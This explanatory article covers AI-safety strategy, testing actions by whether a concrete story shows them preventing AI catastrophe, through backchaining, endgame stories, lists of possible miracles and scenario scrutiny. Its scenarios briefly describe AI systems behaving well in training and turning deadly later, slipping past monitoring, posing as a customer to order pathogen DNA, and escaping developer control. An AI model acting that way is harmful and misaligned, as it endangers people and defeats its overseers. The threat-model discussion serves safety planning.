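# Working backwards from survival: testing AI safety actions by whether they could prevent catastrophe

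## What does the test ask of a safety action?

Working backwards from survival is a way of deciding what to do in AI safety, the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about doom, an existential catastrophe in which AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of them test everything they might work on by asking whether they can describe at least one concrete future in which the work makes the difference between doom and survival. If they cannot, they look for other work.

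AI safety needs such a test more than most fields do, because it is hard to observe whether a project worked. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can repeat a safety project many times and count how often humanity survives. A year without a catastrophe also looks the same whether the project helped or not. Day-to-day work is often only distantly connected to the goal as well. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, begins with its author wanting to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone and, that same day, filling out a security form for the Australian government.

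The post's remedy is to have at least one concrete, detailed scenario in which one's work leads to the outcome one wants. Such a scenario is "unreasonably specific", since every added detail makes it less likely to come true. The author accepts this because the scenario is not a forecast. But if a person cannot imagine even one concrete story of how a plan helps, "that's a very bad sign".

### Backchaining

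The post favors finding such stories by backchaining, which means starting from a goal, asking what would bring it about, and repeating the question until the answer is something one can do now. Suppose someone has to be at a wedding in another city at noon on Saturday. She needs the train that gets in at eleven, so she must reach the station by eight. The first Saturday bus leaves at half past eight, so she needs a taxi. A taxi at that hour has to be booked, so she phones for one today. Forward-chaining means starting from what is possible or promising now and following where it leads. The same guest might spend a free evening wrapping the present and packing a bag, which are both sensible things to do, but not find out until Saturday morning that the first bus leaves too late.

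Working backwards from a goal is an old method. The Greek mathematician Pappus described it as a way of finding proofs, and George Pólya popularized it in *How to Solve It* (1945). In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program that compared the current state of a problem with the goal and generated subgoals to reduce the difference. "Backward chaining" later became the standard term for programs that start from a conclusion and search for facts that would establish it. In futures studies, John Robinson coined the term "backcasting" in the early 1980s for planning that picks a desirable future and works back to the policies that could produce it.

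Working backwards saves effort only in some problems. According to a computational model in *Why people predict backward or forward*, an article on research into human planning, backward planning takes fewer predictions when future events outnumber past ones, as in a maze where many corridors lead away from the entrance and few reach the exit. Forward planning takes fewer when many starting points converge on few outcomes. AI safety looks like the maze, at least to a newcomer who could start on any of a hundred projects. It is much less clear how many routes lead to survival, which matters because working backwards can leave a planner stuck on one of them.

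*Defusing AGI Danger*, a post about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), uses the example of a bomb about to go off to show how backchaining, or working backwards from a good outcome, can go wrong. The goal is that nobody gets hurt. Defusing the bomb would achieve that, but it requires knowing about bombs, so the reasoning leads to enrolling in a bomb disposal class, for which there is no time. The post suggests asking instead why the explosion would hurt anyone. It would do so because fragments will fly, people are standing close by, and nothing is in the way. Removing any one of these causes would prevent the injuries, so there are several possible remedies. This approach also has a limit, according to the post. Someone who thinks disaster is the default will take little comfort from removing one cause, just as finding no bug in the first ten lines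 of a thousand-line program is little evidence that the rest is free of bugs. For that person, backchaining from the good outcome is more useful.

Planners outside AI safety call this kind of account a theory of change, meaning the stated chain of causes from an action to its intended result. *Theory of change*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes the usual way of making one. The planner starts with the goal, identifies the step just before it, and works backwards until the first steps are known. Research groups use the method on whole agendas as well as on single projects. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) explains the plans of Orthogonal, an organisation that wants to write down a goal in formal mathematics and then design an AI that pursues it. Backchaining is a core part of the plan, and the account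 of how the world escapes doom need only be remotely plausible.

### What counts as making the difference

A survival story is a concrete account of a future in which humanity avoids doom. Much work could appear in such a story without affecting the outcome, so the test requires a difference-making story, in which doom would have happened without the action. Anyone telling one therefore also has to know the baseline story, which is how the catastrophe happens if they do nothing.

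The test measures an action's counterfactual difference, the gap between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. The alternative is seldom to do nothing. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, a thread of short notes, Bailey weighs a job on the safety team of a frontier AI company against the likeliest alternative, a post at Australia's new AI safety institute. Bailey argues that the company job has to reduce the risk of extinction by more than the institute post would, even if it looks good compared with doing nothing, because doing nothing was never the other option. One reader in the thread replied that a rival candidate would take the job if Bailey turned it down, and did not see how anyone could estimate which of the two was more competent.

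### A prompt, a filter or a permission

People can mean different things when they say that an action "needs a story", and how much the test can get wrong depends on which meaning they have in mind.

The mildest version of the test is a prompt for thought. The post on unreasonably specific stories encourages readers to take five minutes to ask whether they have a clear path from their work to a better future, though it acknowledges that finding one may take longer. A footnote adds that the answer to how the work leads there is sometimes "It doesn't", and that the purpose is to find this out and perhaps change course, rather than to come up with something plausible. This use of the test takes little effort. Even a weak story is useful, because concrete steps are open to criticism. For example, applying the method to a job in evaluations exposes an assumption that the company would slow down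 or add safeguards if an evaluation found a danger.

The post also contains a stronger version of the test, which rejects any action that lacks a story of how it could help. Its author sees two critical paths to a good outcome: raising the chance that people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely, and lowering the chance that they build it unsafely. The author rejects any strategy that is unlikely to help with at least one. This is stricter than requiring only a story, because a person can have a vivid story about a strategy and still think it unlikely to help.

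The third version reverses the filter and treats a story as enough to justify acting, which the post does not endorse. Its author says that finding a story shows that an action can help, but not whether another would help more. Yet people can come to act on this version without stating it. While applying to a frontier company among other places, Bailey resolved to give away all the extra pay that such a job would bring. Bailey's interest in the job dropped almost at once, before any offer. Bailey concludes that when impact is so hard to calculate, it is easy to follow money and status as long as the work has "a plausible path to impact". This is one person's report of their own motives, and a reader suggested instead that the thought of paying out large donations is unpleasant in itself. Still, the story about reducing risk was the same before and after the promise, so it wasn't the only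 thing that had made the job attractive.

### One positive term in a sum

A formula from elementary probability shows what the filter can and cannot do. Let a world be a full description of everything that bears on survival and that the action cannot change: how hard it is to make AI safe, which companies lead, how governments are disposed, and so on. Let P(w) be the probability of world w. Let S(w, a) be the chance of survival in that world if a person takes action a, and S(w, not a) the chance if they don't. The value of the action, counting nothing but survival, is

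V(a) = Σ P(w) × [S(w, a) − S(w, not a)]

where Σ means adding up over all the worlds. The bracket is the counterfactual difference in a single world. Adding up P(w) × S(w, a) gives the overall chance of survival with the action, and adding up P(w) × S(w, not a) gives the overall chance without it, so V(a) is how much the action raises or lowers humanity's chances.

Nobody can compute this sum in full. *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post by a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute, treats forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100 as an exercise in imagining worlds, and says that imagining all of them is impossible. The test requires only one term with a positive number in the bracket, for a world that a person can describe.

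That leaves out a lot. Another example in the post on unreasonably specific stories is research into cheaper ways of monitoring AI systems. The hope is that monitoring lets people get useful work out of AI systems that would otherwise be too dangerous to use, and that companies are more likely to adopt it if it is cheap. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| World | Probability | Survival without the research | Survival with it | Contribution to V |
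|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI turns out to be easy | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Safe AI is hard; companies adopt cheap monitoring and it catches a dangerous system | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.002 |
| Safe AI is hard; companies ignore outside research | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Safe AI is hard; cheap monitoring makes companies bolder, and they deploy riskier systems sooner | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.004 |

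The second row is a good story, so the research passes the test. But the total is −0.002, which means the research lowers the chance of survival from 36% to 35.8%. If the last row were slightly less negative, the total would be positive and the research would still pass. Such negative terms are plausible. Bailey lists several for the company job, including that the work might advance AI's abilities more than its safety, and that life inside the company might gradually persuade a researcher that the problem is easier than it is.

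### From some world to a world one can describe

Because probabilities are never negative, the sum can be positive only if the bracket is positive in at least one world. An action that raises the overall chance of survival must therefore help in at least one world.

Even a small, diffuse contribution to the chance of survival must make the difference between doom and survival in some possible future, if those futures are specified in enough detail, including luck, to settle how things turn out. A single vote slightly raises a candidate's chances only because the other voters might split evenly, in which case that vote decides the result. Similarly, if monitoring research raises the chance of survival in a given world from 20% to 24%, some of the detailed ways that world could go must end in doom without the research and in survival with it. This reasoning assumes that there is a fact about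 what would have happened otherwise.

So far the argument is about which worlds are possible, and it is hard to dispute. The test also requires that a person can describe one of them, which no theorem guarantees. Moving from "I can't think of a story" to "there is no story" requires assuming that the person would probably have found one if the action were useful.

How well that premise holds depends on the person. Suppose half the projects someone considers are useful, and they find a story for 90% of the useful ones and 50% of the useless ones. When they can't find a story, the odds are five to one that the project is useless, so failing to find one is a very bad sign. When they do find a story, the chance that the project is useful rises only from 50% to 64%. Someone with less imagination, who finds stories for 55% of useful projects and the same 50% of useless ones, learns almost nothing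 from failing to find one.

Asking for a description still has some value. Someone who suspects that a project might help in a way nobody can specify should usually suspect that it might also do harm in a way nobody can specify, and a story about how it would help is one reason to expect more good than harm. A track record can be another. If a kind of research has often been useful in unforeseen ways, that is a reason to expect a net benefit from it, even for someone who can't describe the world in which it would help. Failing to think of a story should therefore be treated as a warning about a project rather than a reason to reject it outright.

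Too much imagination causes a different problem. A fluent storyteller might find a story for 99% of useful projects and 95% of useless ones. Failing to find a story would still be five times as likely for a useless project as for a useful one, but it would happen for only about 3% of projects. The rest would pass, and passing would be almost no evidence that they were useful. Someone who settles on a project first and looks for the story afterwards has much the same problem, however modest their imagination.

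## How is a story built in which the action prevents catastrophe?

Planners can avoid fitting a story to a favorite project by starting with the catastrophe. Ivan Vendrov's September 2022 essay *AI Safety Endgame Stories* describes how to do this. The planner first writes a baseline story that ends in catastrophe, then looks for points where their actions could have changed the ending.

### Writing the catastrophe first

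Vendrov's baseline story is about an imaginary AI company, Magma. At some point this century, Magma develops a transformative AI system, meaning one powerful enough to change the whole world. Its employees run safety checks and conclude that the system is safe enough. They release it slowly, in stages, and monitor it carefully. But the system is unsafe, the monitoring isn't good enough, and the release sets off a chain of events that ends in an existential catastrophe.

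Magma's employees are not reckless, which makes the story harder to change. Magma already tests its systems, so adding "Magma should test its systems" wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. The planner has to explain which further check would have caught the problem, or why Magma would have held back a system that had passed. Cold Takes' blog post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells several such stories with a similar assumption. In them, people prepare little for AI systems that form dangerous goals of their own, but they do test the systems, and companies have to reach some level of safety before they can sell them.

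Next, the planner assumes that some sequence of actions, open to them or their organization, would avert the catastrophe. Vendrov calls such a sequence a decisive intervention. In most possible worlds the assumption is false, since one person's choices would make no difference to Magma. But it narrows the search to the worlds where a decisive intervention exists, without establishing how likely those worlds are.

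### Starting from the last link

Vendrov advises against asking next what the first few actions would be. They would most likely be to think hard, talk to experts and recruit more people, which is how any successful project starts. A planner would write down much the same steps for an international treaty on AI as for a safer way of training it, so the steps can't help them choose between the two.

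The treaty story might end with Magma's lawyers telling its managers that they may not train the system, while the training story might end with an engineer running different code. Once the planner has an ending in mind, it is clearer whom to recruit, because a treaty needs diplomats and a training method needs engineers.

To find other possible endings, Vendrov reduces the baseline story to its basic structure, in which a group of people makes a piece of technology and the technology destroys the world. Any other ending has to change the technology, the group making decisions about it, or the wider world, and a real rescue would probably change more than one of them.

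### Changing the technology

Most technical safety research aims at a story like this. A researcher develops a technique that makes AI safer while only slightly reducing its performance. The research makes the technique available some years earlier than it otherwise would have been. Magma's release falls within those years, so Magma uses the technique and the catastrophe doesn't happen.

The researcher prevents doom only if Magma releases its system after the research has produced the technique but before the technique would have arrived anyway. If the release is earlier, the research comes too late, and if it is later, the research makes no difference.

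Vendrov then asks how the technique would prevent the catastrophe. It might be a small change to the training method that Magma adopts at once because it is easy to make and good for business. It might be an advance in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, that lets Magma see the danger and call off the release. Vendrov also includes technologies other than AI, such as brain emulation, the reproduction of a human brain's workings in a computer, because it could compete with AI economically. He also speculates that the cryptocurrency boom of 2021 may have accidentally slowed AI down by drawing away computing power and programmers.

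In most of these stories, Magma has to know about the technology, be able to use it and have a reason to. Telling Magma about it can backfire, because many insights that make AI safer can also make it more powerful.

Vendrov argues that one person or a small team could change how AI develops, even though huge numbers of researchers and engineers work on it, because technology can settle into what he calls attractor states. Once an approach becomes the best available, everyone uses and improves it, so a small lead can grow until no rival can catch up. A small effort at the right time could decide which approach gets that lead.

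He illustrates this with an invented case. There are two ways to build transformative AI, one safe and one unsafe, and the safe way needs twice as much computing power for the same performance. Ten improvements are yet to be discovered, each of which doubles efficiency, but an improvement to one approach doesn't help the other. By default the unsafe approach wins because it needs less computing power. Then a well-timed burst of research finds two improvements to the safe approach, which now needs half as much computing power as the unsafe one. Nearly everyone switches, later improvements also go to the safe approach, and the unsafe one falls further behind. When Magma builds its system, perhaps decades later, it builds a safe one.

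With the same numbers, the push has to come early. One improvement to the safe approach would only bring it level with the unsafe one. If researchers had already found five improvements to the unsafe approach, the safe one would need seven to take the lead, and few people would still be looking for them. The story also depends on improvements to one approach not carrying over to the other. If each one helped both equally, the safe approach would remain twice as expensive no matter how many improvements researchers found.

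Vendrov's real example is the research organization Ought, which hoped to make AI that works through steps humans can follow so useful that developers would have less reason to train systems only on their final results. One reader of the essay suggested pursuing a similar outcome through hardware. Companies would build standard components, such as one for vision, directly into chips, and anyone training a whole system from scratch would have to spend far more to compete. Safety researchers could then study parts that change slowly. The suggestion was specific enough for another reader to raise two objections. A company that fixes its circuits in silicon can't retrain them, the reader argued, so it is unlikely to stay competitive. The reader added that safety depends on what steers a system's plans and hardly at all on its vision.

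### Changing the decision maker

The planner can instead take the technology as given and ask who decides to release it. Vendrov's answer includes Magma's employees, investors, regulators and competitors, and people who influence the culture around it. In one of his stories, someone explains AI safety to machine-learning researchers in terms that make sense to them. The researchers come to prefer companies that firmly commit to releasing AI safely. Magma needs these researchers more than anything else, so it has to make an enforceable commitment, which prevents the catastrophe.

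A planner can question each of these links. For instance, researchers might agree with every argument about safety and still be tempted by a better-paid job, as Bailey was.

In another story, the planner's political work leads to an international agreement, comparable to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, that forbids certain AI systems or requires safeguards for them. The agreement is strong enough to bind the leading company, Magma, which therefore doesn't build or release the system. Vendrov also suggests more modest versions, such as national rules in the United States and China or an agreement among the leading companies.

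One objection to the American version is that the United States would lose its lead over China by slowing down. Forethought, a research group, disputes this in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (October 2026). It argues that the US could probably slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead. If that is right, this step in the treaty story is more plausible than the objection suggests, though the story still has to explain how the treaty gets signed.

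In the essay's simplest story, the planner becomes Magma's chief executive, or the deciding vote on a committee, and says no. Very few people could do this, but many more could inform or advise the person who does. Vendrov worries that such stories encourage people to seek power.

He also describes a story in which the action only appears to prevent catastrophe. The planner funds, founds or joins SafeOrg, a more cautious company, which overtakes Magma and decides not to release the dangerous system. But Magma still finishes its own system at about the same time as in the baseline story, or sooner if it learns something from SafeOrg. Magma then releases it, and the catastrophe still happens.

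The SafeOrg story therefore needs another step. SafeOrg could use its lead to do safety research that Magma adopts, to persuade Magma to wait, or to prepare the world for Magma's release. Money or political influence could often do the same, so Vendrov treats overtaking Magma mainly as a way of gaining resources, comparable to investing or lobbying. He makes an exception for plans that need access to the most advanced systems, when Magma wouldn't provide that access at any price. A planner can catch a missing step like this one by checking the baseline story for a sentence that is no longer true, since in the SafeOrg story every sentence about Magma is still true.

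### Changing the wider world

If Magma will release the system whatever anyone does, the only way left to avoid doom is to make the world able to withstand it. Vendrov finds this kind of ending the hardest to think about in general terms, because the right defense depends on how the system does its damage. The baseline story therefore has to describe how the damage happens, in more detail than "a chain of events."

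He suggests regulating the companies that make DNA to order, in case the danger is biological. With the details filled in, the story might go like this. Magma's system designs a pathogen and, posing as a customer, orders the DNA for it. The manufacturer screens the order, as required by a rule the planner helped pass, and refuses it. The pandemic never starts, even though Magma has released the same unsafe system as before.

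That defense would do nothing against a system that attacked computer networks or manipulated political leaders. For those cases, Vendrov suggests repairing critical security flaws or cutting key decision makers off from the internet. Shelters, from nuclear submarines to space colonies, would help in more situations. They might keep some people alive through an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter, but not through a superintelligence that keeps improving itself and expands at the speed of light. Better institutions might help in even more situations, but they aren't aimed specifically at preventing extinction, and in the wrong hands they could make it more likely.

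### Why a delay of a few months counts

In all these stories the planner succeeds if Magma's catastrophe doesn't happen, even if that gives humanity only a few more months. This is much less ambitious than a "pivotal act", an AI safety term that Vendrov defines as an intervention that averts all existential risk from AI. He chooses the smaller goal because any plan for lasting safety would have to deal with Magma anyway, so much of the thinking carries over, and because lasting safety may be impossible. He compares the situation to cryptography, where he thinks people may never find a perfect way to encrypt messages, but enough imperfect measures together keep communication very secure most of the time. Humanity might similarly survive by putting off catastrophe a few years at a time.

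A delay prevents catastrophe only if something useful happens in the extra time. Suppose researchers are working on a safeguard that would make Magma's system safe, but it will be ready four months after Magma's planned release. Speeding up the research by six months would make the safeguard ready two months before the release. Delaying the release by six months would have the same result. Either action prevents the catastrophe exactly when the safeguard would otherwise have been up to six months late.

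This gives a rough way to value a delay. If the safeguard is equally likely to arrive in any month of the ten years after the planned release, a six-month delay has a 6 in 120 chance, or 5%, of preventing the catastrophe. The ten-year period is invented, and the real chance would be lower if the delay also held up the safeguard. That could happen if researchers needed to study Magma's most advanced system to develop the safeguard.

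The essay's readers disagreed about whether a company would wait at all. One expected commercial pressure to drive companies ever faster. Someone replied that, despite this pressure, the leaders of any of the leading labs at the time could delay a release by at least a few months, and more likely by several years. The first reader remained pessimistic about several years. A story that needs only a few months therefore doesn't depend on the longer delay, which they disagreed about most.

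### Working back from miracles

Vendrov asks the planner to find the decisive action. A planner can also start with developments that might save humanity, wherever they come from, and then ask what to do about them. Akash and Thomas Larsen list 19 such developments in *Possible miracles* (2022). Akash had spent many hours with colleagues studying the ways humanity could fail, and was convinced by many of the arguments in *List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's catalog of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. *Possible miracles* was an attempt to ask instead how humanity might win.

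Some items on the list depend on people. A newcomer might approach alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, from a completely new angle. According to the list, the field has fewer than 300 researchers, and little effort has gone into reaching people outside the United States and Britain. Accidents with weaker AI systems might also frighten companies into shifting some of their work from making AI powerful to making it safe.

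Others depend on how the technology turns out. There might be a stage at which language models are powerful enough to help substantially with alignment research but still weak enough to align. Akash includes this possibility but thinks there is probably no such stage. In the last item on the list, researchers might learn to emulate human brains before anyone builds AGI, and then run copies of alignment researchers a thousand times faster than the originals. Akash warns that these copies might take power themselves or build a dangerous AI by accident.

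The next step is to work backwards from each item to projects that would make it more likely, or that would help people notice it in time. The list includes some starting points. If the answer may come from someone with an unusual background, one could run training programs for philosophers or recruit in countries the field has neglected. If better conversations might persuade the heads of AI companies to put more into safety, one could organize well-planned meetings with them or write the rigorous introduction to AI risk that Akash thought was missing. If those leaders already want to be careful but don't know how, one could build tests that a system must pass before release.

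This works less well for facts about the technology that nobody controls. One example from the list is that AI systems may become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, because they start to use human concepts. No project can change whether that is true. But someone would still need tools to find those concepts and recognize a dangerous plan among them. A project to develop the tools could prevent catastrophe if the systems are easy to interpret but nobody else has built the tools to do it.

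Akash had misgivings about the word "miracle" because it suggests that the chance of success is extremely low, perhaps under 1%, and encourages people to wait and hope rather than try to make things happen. "Reasons for Hope" and "Possible Victory Conditions" seemed too cheerful for a situation that looked so difficult. The word "miracle" also fits some items badly. For example, Akash and Thomas remark that only people who are very pessimistic about current research would call it a miracle if existing safety methods, perhaps in combination, turned out to be good enough.

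### From survival back to a morning's work

A project such as "build tests that a system must pass" is too broad to be someone's daily task. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* gets most of the way to such a task with the example of a job on the evaluations team at OpenBrain, an imaginary AI company. The team tests whether an AI system is dangerous, in this case because of biological risks such as an engineered pandemic. The post's author picked biology more or less at random from a list of possible dangers. The table below follows the post's chain backwards from survival and adds an invented task at the end.

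| Link | What has to be true | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survival | Humanity survives because nobody builds an unsafe superintelligence. Evaluations give information and don't make a system safer themselves, so this is the path they can help with. | Rarely |
| 2. Decision | Somebody makes a critical decision, either to regulate AI or to hold back a system that evaluations have flagged. | Rarely |
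| 3. Employer | OpenBrain is more likely to listen to its own evaluators than to outsiders, so it makes sense to work there. | When changing jobs, or when OpenBrain changes how it makes decisions |
| 4. Response (weakest link) | Biological risk is worrying enough that a bad result could lead OpenBrain to withhold a system or slow down. | When OpenBrain changes its safety policy or responds to a bad result |
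| 5. Evaluation | This particular evaluation tells OpenBrain something important about biological risk. | For every new evaluation |
| 6. Contribution | Working on it gives the team a chance to find a real danger while OpenBrain can still act. | For every new evaluation |
| 7. This morning | The evaluator reviews a batch of proposed test questions and removes those that any system could answer from a textbook. | Every day |

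The post's author thinks the biggest assumption is that OpenBrain has a reasonable chance of responding to its evaluators in a way that prevents unsafe superintelligence. The author says anyone who doesn't believe this should see far less value in the job. Evidence is needed to tell whether real companies act on evaluations. But the link requires both that OpenBrain responds and that its response affects whether it builds unsafe superintelligence. For example, OpenBrain might train the system to refuse questions about pathogens, release it, and go straight on to build a more powerful one. That could prevent a pandemic, which would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't produce the kind of survival described in the first link.

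The third link has a weakness too. Bailey mentions that safety work at a frontier company might deal mainly with near-term risks to the company's reputation or profits, and do little or nothing about extinction. OpenBrain might then listen closely to its evaluators, but their warnings would have little to do with extinction.

More detail would make both links easier to judge. A footnote to the post describes a journalist who knew exactly which Biden administration official an article was meant to reach. An evaluator could similarly find out who at OpenBrain approves releases and what result would make that person stop one. If nobody at the company can name such a result, the fourth link is doubtful.

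The post recommends that the evaluator check only the last two links of its chain, the fifth and sixth in the table, for each new evaluation, and return to the earlier ones less often. Suppose the team proposes a test of whether a system can help someone fix a failed laboratory experiment. If an existing test already measures this well, the fifth link fails, and the evaluator can move on to another test without rethinking their whole career. If the evaluator switched from biology to cyberattacks, they would need to check the fourth link again, because OpenBrain might take one danger more seriously than the other.

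Vendrov's procedure adds a question about the sixth link: what would OpenBrain have done without this evaluator? In the baseline story, OpenBrain runs its existing tests, the system passes, and OpenBrain releases it. The new evaluation therefore has to find a danger that those tests miss. If a colleague would have written the same evaluation a month later, the evaluator makes a difference only if OpenBrain would have released the system within that month.

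## Why use a story that will almost certainly not come true?

Every link in a survival story can fail, so adding links makes the story less likely to come true. Suppose a story has six links, as the OpenBrain evaluator's story does before it reaches the morning's task. If each link has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole story has a 1 in 64 chance of coming true, or about 1.6%. Even if each link has an 80% chance, the whole story has only about a one in four chance.

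People who write detailed futures know that they will almost certainly not come true. For *What 2026 looks like*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and continued this way to 2026. He had to make up a lot to reach the level of detail he wanted. He did not claim that the result was likely, only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible.

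### Adding up unlikely routes

The same action might help in many different ways. Suppose there are twenty stories in which it makes the difference between doom and survival. Each has a 1 in 64 chance of coming true, and no two can both come true. The action would then have a 20 in 64 chance, or about 31%, of preventing doom, even though any particular story would almost certainly not come true.

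A family deciding whether to buy a smoke alarm might imagine an electric blanket catching fire at three o'clock on a February morning, and the alarm waking them in time. That fire will almost certainly never happen, but that is no reason to reject the alarm, which would work just as well if a candle started a fire in June. The family could also imagine a horseshoe over the front door falling on a burglar's head. The alarm is the better purchase because it helps in far more stories, which the family can't tell from how improbable any one story is.

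Some details make a story less likely without weakening the case for the action. If the evaluator's story has the decisive test result arriving on a Tuesday, its chance drops from 1.6% to about 0.2%. But the result would be just as useful on any other day, and the seven versions together still have a 1.6% chance. Every version needs OpenBrain to be willing to act on a bad result, so the case for the action does depend on that detail.

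Links that many stories share can greatly reduce the total. The table below again uses twenty stories of six links, each with a 50% probability. This time more than one story can come true, and the stories are independent apart from the shared links.

| Links that all twenty stories share | Chance that at least one story comes true |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| The first | 24% |
| The first three | 12% |
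| The first five | 3% |

In the last row, twenty stories give the planner hardly a better chance than two. The same is true for someone who lists twenty ways an evaluation could persuade a company to stop, if the company wouldn't stop for any evaluation.

Adding up the probabilities of overlapping stories would also count some futures more than once. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), gives policymakers five futures on which to test their plans. GO-Science warns that the five are not mutually exclusive, since the real future will include elements of each.

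Nobody can list every way a project could prevent catastrophe, so a planner with one story has to guess how many others there are. One way to do this is to change parts of the story. If it still works with another company, another year and another kind of danger, there are probably many others like it. If every change makes it fail, it may be the only one. However, the story isn't a random sample, because the planner went looking for one in which the project works. Finding it shows that at least one such story exists, but not how many.

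### What writing a plan out reveals

A vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but it would hide what the plan depends on. Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo argue this in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). Their organization had already published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and was preparing another about what the US government should do. Scenario scrutiny means trying to write a plausible scenario in which a policy makes the world better, and they think many AI policies fail this test.

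Sometimes there turns out to be no policy. A person might call for the "democratic, multinational development of AGI" but, when asked to describe it, have little in mind beyond the thought that democracy is good. In other cases the policy depends on a bad analogy. Governments might plan to retrain workers because they did so after earlier waves of automation. Turner and Kokotajlo ask what happens after AI automates all knowledge work. Office workers might retrain for manual jobs, but the automated researchers might then solve robotics and automate those jobs too.

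A plan can also stop too early. Many AI strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and Turner and Kokotajlo quote the writer Gwern asking what comes next. Suppose the United States wins and China begins a crash program that will catch up in a year. The United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China a license or enjoying the economic growth. The goal of winning the race doesn't determine which of these it should do, or whether any of them would make winning worthwhile.

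Their example of a policy that misses the main problem is liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system is aligned. DeepCent, a Chinese competitor, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, and it will lose its lead if it stops. Liability might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma.

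Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability could do better in another future, such as one where the main danger is people misusing AI and the courts survive long enough to make OpenBrain pay. The result of the scrutiny therefore depends on the scenario. It is still useful, because a critic and a supporter of liability may learn that they agree about the law but disagree about which future is more likely.

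Most of these examples are deliberately simple versions of proposals, so they are weak evidence about how often the exercise improves a real one. The best evidence in the post comes from its authors' own work. In their new scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could program better than any human. They realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check that both sides were complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. They added a crash program to develop it, which also changed what they thought governments should be doing now.

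To find such gaps, Turner and Kokotajlo recommend asking "what happens next?" and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests. For example, a government that signs a treaty against its interests will probably look for a way out of it. One reader objected that the second question is useless for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. Turner and Kokotajlo allow for irrational actors, as long as the writer explains their behavior. This exception is hard to use because a writer who needs a leader to do something unlikely can always call it a whim.

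The AI Futures Project post treats a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, just as a construction firm must submit a blueprint before anyone will consider its bid. Turner and Kokotajlo designed the exercise mainly for grand plans, but they also have a version for small policies. The planner adds the policy to the future they expect by default. If the ending stays the same, they imagine a future in which the policy does matter, then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to distort the default story to reach it. This is close to the test for a difference-making story, but has the advantage of taking the distortion into account.

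### How much detail is enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, offered several guesses about why so little concrete writing existed on how AI could lead to catastrophe. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people write vaguer accounts that might be right. It is also unclear what anyone would do with the story. A story written in a reasonable amount of time will contain mistakes that are obvious to readers with the right background, and expecting this makes publishing it demoralizing. Writing one is also slow and hard. Finally, many of the people most interested in the future of AI expect it to advance extremely fast, which leaves less of a story to tell.

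Christiano uses concrete stories in his research, though his are about failure. He takes a proposed way of training an AI and looks for a story in which it ends in disaster. He starts with a trivial version, in which the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened. He then makes it more concrete, for example by describing what kind of model the training produced and why that model behaves well during training but decides to kill people in a new situation. Next he challenges the story, perhaps by arguing that training would have produced some other model more easily. If the details contradict each other, he tries different ones.

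He stops adding detail when he is fairly convinced that the rest could be filled in consistently with everything he knows about the world. He can't complete the story, because a model may have a billion parameters and he would have to specify them all. So he lets himself make any part more concrete, but only a limited number of times before he accepts the story as plausible enough.

Another researcher told Christiano that this stopping point depends on intuition that others might not be able to copy. The researcher offered a story that seemed to fit any algorithm, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano replied that he basically starts from there, and wants to know what about that rule and circumstance leads the model to kill someone. They agreed that the method requires judgment.

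Adding detail makes a story less probable, but Christiano's method shows how it can still be useful. He tests the claim that some complete version of the story exists, and filling in one version doesn't make that claim any less likely. A planner can test "our monitoring research helps and humanity survives" the same way, by asking who uses the research, what they catch with it and why they then stop. If every answer leads to a contradiction, there may be no complete version.

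Christiano wants an algorithm that works in every plausible case, so he goes back to change it if he finds one plausible story in which it fails. But a planner who finds one plausible story in which an action succeeds can conclude only that the action might help.

### Why detail makes a story seem more likely

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, though it can't be. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every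 feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Experts make this mistake too. In July 1982 the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate more than tripled.

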